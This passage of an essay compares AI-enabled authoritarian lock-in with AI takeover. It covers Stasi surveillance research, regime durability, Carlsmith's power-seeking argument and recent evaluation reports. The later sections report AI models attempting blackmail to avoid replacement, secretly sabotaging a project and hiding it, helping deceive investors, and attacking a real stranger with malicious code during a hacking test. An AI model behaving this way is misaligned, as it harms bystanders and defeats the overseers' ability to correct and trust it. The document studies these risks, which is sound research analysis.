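Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Each district's Stasi office chose its own surveillance strategy, but districts could not make laws, so surveillance could change at the border while most other policies stayed the same. A simple comparison of all counties would be misleading, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to towns that were already different. In the raw data, people from counties with more informers trusted strangers slightly more.

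A county might still have had more informers than its neighbour for some local reason, such as a strong opposition group. The researchers therefore predicted each county's number of informers from the average in the rest of its district. They used only the predicted differences, which should reflect the district office's habits rather than the county's own history. They also checked that neighbouring counties had not already differed in voter turnout, unemployment and self-employment in the 1920s and 1930s.

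A survey that began in East Germany in June 1990 let them follow people according to where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell. On average, 0.38% of a county's population were informers of the kind that spied on people. An increase of one standard deviation, or about 14 more informers per 10,000 people, had these effects:

| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
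| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income | €84 lower |
| Time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |

The effect on trust is small for any one person, but the loss of income is about as large as expected from 0.6 fewer years of schooling. People from heavily watched counties were less interested in politics immediately after reunification, but the gap in income and unemployment did not appear until the mid-1990s. That order fits the researchers' theory that lower trust and cooperation led to worse economic results.

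The effects faded somewhat, but those on income and unemployment were still measurable in the late 2000s, almost twenty years after the Stasi was dissolved. They were weaker among people born in 1974 or later, who spent only part of their childhood under the regime. Lichter and colleagues expect them to be weaker still for people born after reunification, so this damage looks long-lasting but not permanent.

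The study compares more and less heavily watched parts of one country, so it can't measure how much the Stasi harmed East Germany as a whole. It also concerns surveillance by informers, which AI would partly replace. Informers were friends, colleagues and neighbours, which gave people good reason to distrust one another. Someone caught by a camera or a message filter may blame the state and still trust the neighbours. Automated surveillance could therefore do less damage to trust between people, unless they suspect that someone they know supplied the data.

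### Applying the record to regimes with AI

Dictatorships were already lasting longer before most of them had useful AI, so AI can't have caused most of the increase. Digital tools may have contributed, but researchers who followed the same regimes over time found no clear effect of digital repression on survival. Facial recognition has been good enough for mass use only since the mid-2010s, and a decade is a short time to judge its effect on regimes that last 25 years on average.

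For example, suppose 20 dictatorships have used AI heavily for five years. At a yearly risk of 4%, about four of them should have fallen, and if AI had halved the risk, about two. But even if AI made no difference, two or fewer would fall about one time in four. With 30 regimes over ten years, about ten should fall at 4% and five or six at 2%, and a gap that large would be harder to attribute to chance. Researchers would also have to account for prior stability, because countries able to afford a great deal of AI, such as China, were often stable before they used it.

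Past collapse rates may also be a poor guide if AI changes what causes regimes to collapse. Most of the dictators in the historical data fell because other people turned against them, so the rates are weak evidence about a ruler who needs far fewer people to stay in power. They are still the best starting point for estimating how long a ruler will last if he uses AI to watch dissidents but depends on the same generals as before.

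The record on severity shows which parts of a catastrophe narrow AI systems could affect. Most of Mao's victims starved after local officials exaggerated the harvest and the state took grain that villages needed. Software that estimates crops from satellite images could have exposed the false reports, so better information might make some catastrophes less likely even under a dictator.

Stalin's government kept taking grain from Ukraine after it knew people were starving, so information alone would not have been enough to stop the famine. In January 1933 it ordered the police to stop peasants from leaving in search of food. By March the police had caught about 220,000 people, mostly by checking roads and trains, and had sent most of them back to their villages. A modern state could use facial recognition and automatic ticket blocks to stop many of the people those patrols missed.

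## Could control become permanent without general intelligence?

Writers on AI and dictatorship often fail to distinguish three claims: that AI could make a ruler's control last longer, for centuries, or forever. Even a modest fall in a regime's yearly risk of collapse would make its control likely to last longer, and narrow AI systems might cause one. Control has lasted for centuries without AI, as when the Tokugawa shoguns ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868. There is no historical example of permanent control, though no regime has had AI for long.

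Only the third claim describes an existential catastrophe by the usual definition. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as one kind of existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also base their definition on whether humanity can recover. A world dictatorship that lasted a thousand years might be the worst thing that had ever happened, but it would take up only 0.1% of the time if humanity survived for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species.

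People living under such a regime could not know whether its control would prove permanent. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers a definition based on what actually happens. Under that definition, a takeover that proved short-lived was never an existential catastrophe, however permanent it looked. She also considers a definition based on expected value, which could count the same takeover as an existential catastrophe because of how bad the future looked at the time. On either definition, someone who predicts permanent control has to show that escape is very unlikely, and pointing to a strong government is not enough.

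### What ended the totalitarian regimes

In "The Totalitarian Threat," a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether the worst regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived by nature or by luck. The chapter is about governments that try to remake human nature, which Caplan considers much less durable than ordinary dictatorships.

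Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died and new leaders changed course. Caplan argues that the new leaders were just unwilling to keep accepting the suffering the old systems caused. In his view, those systems were still workable, because both regimes had been very secure while millions of their people starved.

He thinks the main reason was that freer countries existed. Senior officials could see that people there were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it then learns less from the rest of the world and may become weak enough to conquer. Tokugawa Japan, for example, kept most foreigners out for two centuries and could not resist when American warships arrived in 1853.

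A totalitarian world government would be stable because its officials would have no freer country to envy and no rival to fall behind. A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be almost as stable. Caplan also feared technologies that solve the problem of succession. Brain scans or genetic tests could keep secret sceptics out of the ruling party, and medicine could keep the ruler alive.

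Caplan worried less about better surveillance than about some other technologies. He expected it to make dissidents easier to find without making a totalitarian regime last longer, since Soviet leaders after Stalin kept the country afraid by jailing only a few thousand people a year. His view is a problem for the argument that narrow AI could make control permanent, because narrow AI is best at surveillance.

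Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, a figure he repeated on Econlib (2008). He raised it to 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1% if the number did not fall. These figures imply that he gave a single world government at most a 20% chance of forming. He admitted that his estimates involved guesswork, and they concern control that lasts for centuries, not permanent control.

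The historical evidence is also thin. Caplan himself counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. He may dismiss economic failure too quickly. Soviet growth had slowed badly by 1985, and this was one of Mikhail Gorbachev's main reasons for attempting reform, although it did not force him to.

### How general AI could preserve a ruler's aims

Caplan's chapter hardly mentions AI. In a footnote, he reports Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a breakthrough in AI could let one country subjugate the others, and replies that no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years if no outside power could stop them.

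Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, summarises how AGI could make control permanent. A dominant power writes a constitution, which can be very complicated, and trains an AGI to understand it and want to enforce it. The AGI then runs the country, or settles disputes for police and military machines that all obey the constitution. Its owners store copies in many places so that no single attack or accident destroys it. As the working versions learn and change, the original can check whether they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means.

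Some of these steps are possible with narrow systems:

| Step | Does it need general intelligence? |
|---|---|
| Store the ruler's instructions without errors | No, ordinary files and backups can do this |
| Apply them to situations nobody foresaw | Yes |
| Check that the enforcers still follow them | Partly: software can detect an altered file, but not whether a minister's new policy fits the ruler's aims |
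| Watch people and use force against them | Mostly no |
| Replace every engineer, official and scientist | Yes |

The most important difference between narrow systems and an AGI appears when the ruler dies. An AGI with the old ruler's aims could refuse to work for a successor who didn't share them. Narrow systems preserve the power of whoever controls them, but not that person's aims. The interior ministry's message sorter would work just as well for the next minister, even if that minister wanted to free every prisoner.

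The AGI argument also has weaknesses. It assumes that engineers can give an AGI exactly the aims they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case that this could be the most important century in history, and called his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

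### What narrow systems could do about each cause of collapse

Narrow systems could help a ruler choose an heir by searching the candidates' messages for signs of doubt. On the night before Gorbachev became Soviet leader, he told his wife that they could not go on living like this. They talked in the garden because they assumed the house was bugged. If everyone had been made to wear a microphone, the police might have heard him, but an officer would then have had to report the man about to become his boss. Narrow systems also cannot make an heir keep wanting what the old ruler wanted.

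Longer life would postpone the problem of a ruler's death. Specialised biological models might help to develop treatments for ageing, though no current treatment is close to stopping it. Even a ruler who never aged could die in an accident or from an illness. If his yearly risk of death were 1 in 2,000, roughly that of a young adult in a rich country, he would live another 2,000 years on average. MacAskill imagines a digital Stalin who could copy himself into every seat of the Politburo, but a copy of a whole human mind would have general intelligence.

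Dictators usually lose power through splits among insiders, and software could make plotting harder by tracking officers' meetings and requiring several codes to move troops. But someone has to run the software, and that person can become a threat to the other insiders. Lavrentiy Beria controlled the Soviet secret police when Stalin died in March 1953, and by the end of June his colleagues had used army officers to arrest him. Better surveillance would have made Beria more dangerous to them and given them a stronger reason to act. It could have warned him of the plot, but a deputy who saw the warning first could have used it to his own advantage.

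Narrow AI can guide weapons and detect attacks, but it can't guarantee that a country's science keeps up with its rivals'. MacAskill suggests that future technology could favour defenders so strongly that no state could conquer another, although in the past attackers have eventually overcome defences such as castles and trenches. North Korea's nuclear weapons already discourage an invasion, so a regime may not need much AI to protect itself from foreign enemies, but these weapons don't stop North Koreans from finding out how people live in the South.

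Economic failure is less dangerous to a ruler than it seems, if Caplan is right about Stalin and Mao. Narrow AI systems could still reduce it through known tasks such as predicting harvests, running ports and detecting tax evasion. But a regime that hopes to last for many centuries will also face crop diseases, shortages and disasters that nobody has prepared for, and it will need people who can think freely enough to deal with them.

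Dictators often don't know what is happening in their own countries, because officials are afraid to tell them. Satellites and sensors can provide information that doesn't depend on those officials, and could have exposed the false harvest reports under Mao. But a ruler can still ignore accurate information, as Stalin did in 1941 when he had overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Officials can also learn to manipulate whatever the sensors measure.

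Loss of belief is hardest to prevent with narrow tools. Censorship can keep ordinary people from learning about a freer country, but the officials who decide what to censor have to know about it. Chatbots can spread propaganda, but the evidence so far suggests that covert persuasion changes opinions only slightly. In MacAskill's scenario, a dictator does not need to persuade or watch anybody, because most of the population are AI systems designed to support him.

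### A world state with human heirs

Suppose a single government rules the world, and its narrow AI systems hear every conversation, detect every crime and send machines to arrest the culprit. No foreign country remains, but the engineers, officials and ruler's heirs are still human. Bostrom's *The vulnerable world hypothesis* describes surveillance almost this complete, in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that "freedom officers" monitor. Bostrom proposed it as a way to stop individuals from using new technologies to destroy civilisation. Caplan feared that people would accept a world government for this kind of reason and then be unable to get rid of it.

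An ordinary uprising would fail in this world, because the police would arrest its organisers after their first conversation. The government could still break at the top. A new ruler could decide to relax control, and the machines would obey. For example, if a new ruler takes over every 25 years, a thousand years contain 40 successions. The chance that none of the new rulers is a reformer depends on how well the regime chooses its heirs:

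| Chance of a reformer at each succession | No reformer in 1,000 years | No reformer in 10,000 years | No reformer in 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | almost zero | almost zero |
| 1% | 67% | 2% | almost zero |
| 0.1% | 96% | 67% | 2% |

The regime could plausibly last a thousand years if its leaders chose their successors carefully, which perfect surveillance would help them do. To last forever, it would need a selection process that almost never failed, even though the people running it might change their minds.

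The engineers who maintain the system are another weak point. Without telling anyone, an engineer could add an exemption for certain people and disguise it as a mistake. Other engineers would check the work, but they could make the same change. With general AI, the regime could maintain the system without any engineers.

Officials in distant regions would also need authority over some of the machines, and one of them might use those machines to break away. Even a small independent country would again give the regime's elite something to compare the regime with. Disasters could also weaken the regime's control. If a huge solar storm disabled much of the network, narrow systems could not work out how to rebuild it, and the government would depend on whoever could.

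People would not necessarily become free as a result. One dictatorship often replaces another, and a rebel governor might be as brutal as the ruler. A series of dictatorships could therefore last much longer than any one of them. But without a general AI to hold a fixed set of aims, regimes would keep changing, and each change would be another chance for a better one.

### Holding on until general AI arrives

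A ruler could gain permanent control in stages. MacAskill describes a world government that can secure its power for 10 years, uses those years to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether such a government ever falls depends on how quickly its risk of falling declines. Suppose it has a 10% chance of falling in the first ten years, a 5% chance in the next 20 if it survives those, 2.5% in the next 40, and so on. Its chance of never falling is about 81%. If the risk instead stays at 10% in every period, with each period still twice as long as the last, the government has a 48% chance of lasting 1,270 years but will eventually fall.

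Narrow AI might keep a regime in power through the first few periods. After that, its risk of losing power probably could not keep halving, because the remaining dangers would come mostly from heirs, insiders and unforeseen events. The brain scans and genetic engineering that Caplan describes might reduce some of these dangers without AGI, but the regime would then depend mostly on those technologies rather than on narrow AI.

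The best reply to the claim that narrow systems can't lead to permanent control is that general AI could later remove the remaining dangers to a regime's rule. One that used narrow systems to survive for 50 years might still be in power when someone built an AGI, and could then decide what to use it for. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by AI. It recommends spreading data centres and the main parts of the chip industry across democratic countries before that happens.

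The regime would also need to control the first AGI, or get its own before a rival could use one against it, and the AGI would have to obey. A ruler who had spent decades removing every independent source of power might reasonably be afraid to build an AGI. These conditions are demanding but not far-fetched, since a government that already controlled its country's companies and scientists could take over their AGI project.

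The reply requires dropping the assumption that general intelligence never arrives. MacAskill acknowledges this and cites forecasts from the website Metaculus that put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. On those forecasts, a dictatorship that narrow AI could sustain for only a few decades might still cause an existential catastrophe. If AGI never arrives, each ruler still has to find a loyal heir.

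## Comparison with AI systems that pursue unintended goals

In the best-known argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, AI systems pursue goals that nobody meant to give them, gain power to achieve them, and escape everyone's control. This argument doesn't require a tyrant. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), presents it as six premises about the period up to 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

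| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | General ability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness | 65% | Broad knowledge of the world |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | Nothing more |
| 3. Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive versions that do | 40% | Nothing more |
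| 4. Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Enough to find ways of gaining power |
| 5. Correction fails, and nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Enough to defeat people who adapt |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None, since this is a value judgement |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

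### How much general ability a takeover needs

Carlsmith defines advanced capability as beating the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, science or military strategy. He says this does not require AGI and that many smaller systems could provide it together. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans using a model of the world. A narrow system can do this too, as the program AlphaGo does when it plans its moves in the board game Go.

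Narrow systems lack the strategic awareness that a takeover would require. A system has strategic awareness if its model of the world is broad enough to predict what would happen if it gained more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo's model covers only the Go board, and Carlsmith doesn't think self-driving cars qualify either. A system would therefore need a much broader model than a face-matching program has to take over, though perhaps not one as broad as an AGI's.

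Power-seeking is supposed to follow from planning and strategic awareness, because money, computing power and allies help with almost any ambitious goal, and a system can't pursue its goal once someone switches it off. The fifth premise, that correction fails, probably demands the most ability from the system, because the people correcting it notice the problem and change their methods.

Carlsmith thinks AI systems that don't seek power are less likely to cause an existential catastrophe, because they won't resist when people try to stop them. That is a good reason to worry less about accidents with narrow systems, but it is less reassuring when somebody wants the harm to continue. A surveillance network doesn't protect itself, but the ruler who owns it can jail the people who try to dismantle it. Even in a democracy, the officials behind Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to keep a judge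 from ruling on their method.

### What tests and incidents have found

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in the way people specify their tasks, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power. In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran simulations in which AI models managed email at a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to replace them. Models from every developer tested behaved harmfully in at least some cases. In one version, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs.

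Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on that test, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other failures. In one simulation, a model had to carry out a research project it had objected to. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project without permission in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Only one other model hid its interference, and it did so in one run.

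In a second simulation, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failing startup mislead his investors about money he had paid himself. In another run, it warned the investors even though he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues classify the first run as harmful compliance because the model did what its user wanted. This case is therefore closer to the risks from narrow systems than to a takeover.

The most serious public incident began as an ordinary test of hacking skills. On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to its model Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in total. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted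 malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval.

The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. The conditions were unusually permissive. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute had switched on internet access, switched off the safeguards against hacking, and not told the models to stay off the internet.

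*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked the stranger because it mistook him for part of the exercise. The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that he was real and had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked separately, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

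The researchers also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer, and two of them never did. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably trying too hard to finish its task, though they consider the evidence indirect. If so, the incident is an example of an agent gaining a little influence over someone because it was useful for a task, and does not show that the model wanted lasting power.

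Anthropic found four other incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told, wrongly, that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no others as severe. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four.

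People disagree about how much to blame the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* cites an operational security failure and two alignment problems in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. Both can be right, since better monitoring would limit the damage without changing what the models try to do.

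### What this evidence can show

A simulation can show that a model is capable of harmful behaviour, but it does not reliably show how often the model would behave that way in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for scenarios that produced failures. Twenty runs is also a very small sample. A model that never sabotages the project in 20 runs could still do so up to about 16% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level.

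Tests are harder to interpret when a model recognises them. A model may behave worse than it would in real life if it treats its surroundings as fiction, and better if it suspects that its alignment is being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its 32% may be too high. Newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5 but suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether they were better aligned.

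*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research in four leading models. But UK AISI has warned that its tests might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success.

One real incident refutes the claim that such behaviour happens only in simulations, but it can't show how common the behaviour is or that a more capable system would defeat people trying to stop it. Engineers contained Mythos 5 easily. Settling the matter would require testing whether people can regain control from a system able to take it, and nobody can do that safely. Dictatorships, by contrast, have a long record of terrible harm, though it dates from before rulers had much AI.

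### The four risks side by side

| | Entrenched authoritarian control | Automated enforcement | Concentrated economic power | Agentic misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worst outcome** | Mass killing under a regime that lasts for generations | Persecution of a whole minority | Owners can cut off what millions need to live | Human extinction |
| **Typical outcome** | Fewer protests under an existing dictatorship | Wrong or excessive penalties | Higher profits and weaker workers | An agent exceeds its authority and someone stops it |
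| **Reversibility** | Usually decades, with lasting damage | Weeks to years with good courts | Often decades | Hours for a small incident, perhaps never for a takeover |
| **Who could correct it** | Insiders, soldiers, protesters, foreign states | Courts, journalists, legislators | Legislators, competition authorities, rivals | Developers and governments, but only beforehand |
| **Kind of evidence** | Studies of protest, and history | Documented cases | Economic data, and history | Simulations, a few incidents, theory |
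| **Main uncertainty** | Whether AI makes regimes last longer | How far governments will extend it | Whether partial automation weakens voters | Whether abler systems will seek power and succeed |

The worst outcomes of the three narrow-system risks could happen without general intelligence. Mao and Stalin caused millions of deaths without AI, and North Korea's regime has lasted 78 years. The worst case of enforcement would resemble Xinjiang. The nearest precedent for economic power is the East India Company, which had an army. A modern company without one would need the state's help, or control over something like payments or water. Only misalignment has extinction as its worst outcome, because people who want to rule need a living population.

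Typical outcomes are much milder than the worst cases. Surveillance AI in China seems to have reduced local protests that never threatened the government. Most people subject to automated enforcement get a fine or, at worst, a false debt, and most people affected by economic concentration lose some income or pay higher prices. Misaligned agents today usually do something like ignore a limit on a task, though some do more. One agent published an article personally attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Typical cases are useful for judging present harm, but they are little help in estimating the chance of the worst case.

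Reversibility depends on whether the situation can end and whether the damage can be undone. Most dictatorships end, but a later government can't revive the dead, and the effects of Stasi surveillance on income were still measurable almost twenty years later. Australia refunded the money it had taken under Robodebt, but it could not undo deaths connected to the scheme. Courts and new technology have eventually weakened dominant companies, but an AI system that had taken over would presumably protect itself against every later attempt to remove it, and human extinction would be irreversible.

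A dictator's own officials are often best placed to remove him. Stopping wrongful penalties requires someone with the power to halt the whole system, such as a judge. Competition authorities can act against a dominant company if legislators let them. For misalignment, nearly all the correction has to come early, from the developers who train the systems and the governments that can make those developers stop. AI could also interfere with this correction. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's argument that AI might recruit human allies and leave people unsure whether a crisis was caused by AI or by a government or company abusing it.

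The evidence for automated enforcement is the strongest, because investigators can count its victims, though the worst governments don't let them. Researchers have measured the effect of surveillance on protest fairly well but have found no clear effect on how long regimes survive. Economists have long records of wages and profits but can't easily separate the effects of AI from those of other causes. The case for a takeover depends most on theory, partly because nobody could study a completed takeover afterwards.

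The main uncertainty about authoritarian control is whether AI lowers a regime's yearly risk of collapse. Enforcement technology clearly works, so the risk depends more on which governments adopt it and what they punish. Economic concentration becomes much more dangerous if voters lose influence before machines can replace most workers. On misalignment, researchers most want to know whether the failures seen in today's agents will fade with better training or grow into attempts to gain power.

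### How the ranking depends on the numbers

A simple way to rank the risks is to estimate how much life each would ruin:

expected loss = probability × people affected × years × loss per year

The loss per year is 0 for an ordinary life and 1 for death. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Scenario | Probability | People affected | Years | Loss per year | Expected loss in life-years |
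|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI prolongs a large dictatorship | 10% | 1 billion | 50 | 0.3 | 1.5 billion |
| Automated persecution of a minority | 20% | 10 million | 20 | 0.5 | 20 million |
| Extreme economic concentration | 30% | 1 billion | 30 | 0.05 | 450 million |
| Extinction, counting only people now alive | 1% | 8 billion | 40 | 1 | 3.2 billion |
| Extinction, counting future generations | 1% | 8 billion at a time | 1 million | 1 | 80 trillion |
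| Permanent world dictatorship, counting future generations | 0.1% | 8 billion at a time | 1 million | 0.3 | 2.4 trillion |

If only people now alive count, extinction ranks slightly above the longer dictatorship. Extinction would rank below it if its probability were less than about 0.5%. A sceptic about takeover and a worried expert can therefore agree on how bad each danger would be but rank them in opposite orders.

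Counting future generations makes extinction more than 50,000 times as important as the longer dictatorship. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then rank higher. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing people from existing is a loss in the same sense as killing people, so counting future generations is far from neutral.

A permanent dictatorship can rank as high as extinction even when the distant future is counted. With a loss of 0.3 per year, a 3.3% chance of permanent dictatorship would be about as bad as a 1% chance of extinction. If life under it were worse than death, with a loss of 1.2, a chance of about 0.8% would be enough. But permanent control would probably require general AI. The risks from narrow systems rank highest for someone who thinks AI takeover is very unlikely or who gives little weight to the distant future.

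### Why experts rank the dangers differently

In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation board, warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By takeover, he meant that AI systems would be in charge and that people who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen opposing the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

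Soon afterwards, in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%. He was speaking as a private citizen. He also thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow.

Christiano's warning depends on systems "much better than humans at almost everything", so it isn't an argument about narrow AI. If he is right, an AI takeover is almost certainly a greater risk than the longer dictatorship. In the example, a 50% chance of a takeover that killed everyone would mean an expected loss of 160 billion life-years, about a hundred times that of the dictatorship. Christiano does not claim that everyone would die, but he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would.

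Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, considers such coups comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. He sees the two threats as closely parallel because in each case superhuman AI seizes power, either for itself or for a small group. An extra researcher can usually achieve more on a neglected problem, but neglect does not make a coup more likely or more harmful.

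Critics have pointed out that a coup could reduce expected harm if it prevented an AI takeover by ending the race to build powerful AI. For example, if a coup would be a tenth as bad as a takeover, and the chance of takeover were otherwise 20%, the coup would do less harm than the expected harm it prevented. One reply is that plotters would have to trust their AI with weapons while few people remained to check it, which could make a takeover easier. Both arguments assume very advanced AI. They don't apply to a dictator who relies on face recognition, because it doesn't end the race to build powerful AI and can't seize power from him.

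Others think people are the main danger. In a 2023 essay, the technology investor Marc Andreessen called the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, because AI is not alive and has no goals. He argued that the greatest risk was China winning global dominance in AI and using it for authoritarian control. His dismissal of takeover is weak because, as the simulations show, an AI system doesn't have to be alive to pursue a harmful plan. His fear of authoritarian control is better supported, though as an investor in AI companies he stands to gain from his proposed remedy, faster American development.

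Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, expects countermeasures to keep up with new dangers. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed arguments from a popular podcast and found that LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but differ over how quickly capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun also expects breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. That would make it harder for one company or country to dominate, but it would also give every interior ministry good surveillance tools.

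The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can remain in control of it. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. If AI is a normal technology, they say, inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and authoritarianism become much more important than the catastrophes usually discussed. AI has improved very quickly since they wrote, but institutions can still be slow to adopt it. If they are right, an AI takeover is less likely, but the risks from narrow systems are almost unchanged.

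*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers, asked about both kinds of danger. About 73% thought that rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same about AI worsening economic inequality. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 10% among respondents whose question specified a failure to control AI as the cause.

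The second question covers fewer ways for the disaster to happen, so its answer should not be higher. The wording evidently affected people's answers, which makes small differences between such numbers meaningless. The survey also does not rank the dangers, because people can worry more about a likely harm than about a worse but less likely one. The researchers answered in autumn 2023, before capable AI agents existed.

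### Where the remedies conflict

People can take more than one catastrophic AI risk seriously. *Against racing to AGI* lists five, including takeover by misaligned AGI and the misuse of AGI that obeys its owner, and argues that they rest on substantively different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject another. The paper also argues that a race between countries increases many risks at once, so cooperation to slow the race could reduce several of them.

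Other remedies reduce one danger and increase another. Putting all advanced AI in a single guarded project could limit accidents, because fewer teams would be building dangerous systems and none would have to skip safety work to beat a rival. But it would also give the project's leaders the exclusive access that Forethought fears could lead to a coup. Independent inspectors could help, but a government that wanted to abuse the project would have a reason to remove them.

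Better security has fewer drawbacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Otherwise, he argues, an adversary could steal the algorithms and race ahead when a developer slowed down for safety. Better security would also make it harder for an outsider to plant a hidden loyalty in a model, but it would do little to stop a developer's own leaders from doing so, because they already have access.

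Obedience is a harder problem because training an AI to refuse to help with a coup protects the public from the AI's operators, but people also fear a takeover by an AI that overrules its operators. In the research simulation, each of the 12 models blocked or changed the project without permission in at least two of its 20 runs, usually telling the team. A model that openly declines to take part is much safer than one that secretly changes the work, so developers can try to train models to refuse without sabotaging. Such training doesn't help with narrow systems, because they can't judge an order.

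Open-weight models involve a similar trade-off. They help limit the power of a few companies, but nobody can recall a dangerous model after people have downloaded it. Withholding the newest general model would do little to hinder a government that only wanted to match faces or sort messages.

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes that governments prevent the development of AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but allow powerful tools that lack at least one of these. He suggests legal limits on computing power, together with strict liability for developers whose systems combine all three. If the limits worked, they would greatly reduce the chance of an AI takeover and still leave medicine and science with many useful systems.

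Limits designed to stop AGI would also leave the interior ministry with its message sorter. They would not affect cameras, automatic fines or pricing software, which need neither general intelligence nor unusual amounts of computing power. Aguirre proposes lighter rules for less dangerous systems, but such rules protect people only where the government obeys them. Controls on surveillance and punishment have to restrict what the state may do with any tool, however simple.

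The ban could still help against dictatorship by denying AGI to a regime that had used narrow AI to survive for decades and might otherwise use AGI to make its rule permanent. This would work only if the regime also obeyed the ban, so other countries would have to be able to inspect its data centres and stop it from cheating. An international body strong enough to do that everywhere would itself need limits, though its inspectors could monitor large data centres without monitoring everyone's conversations.
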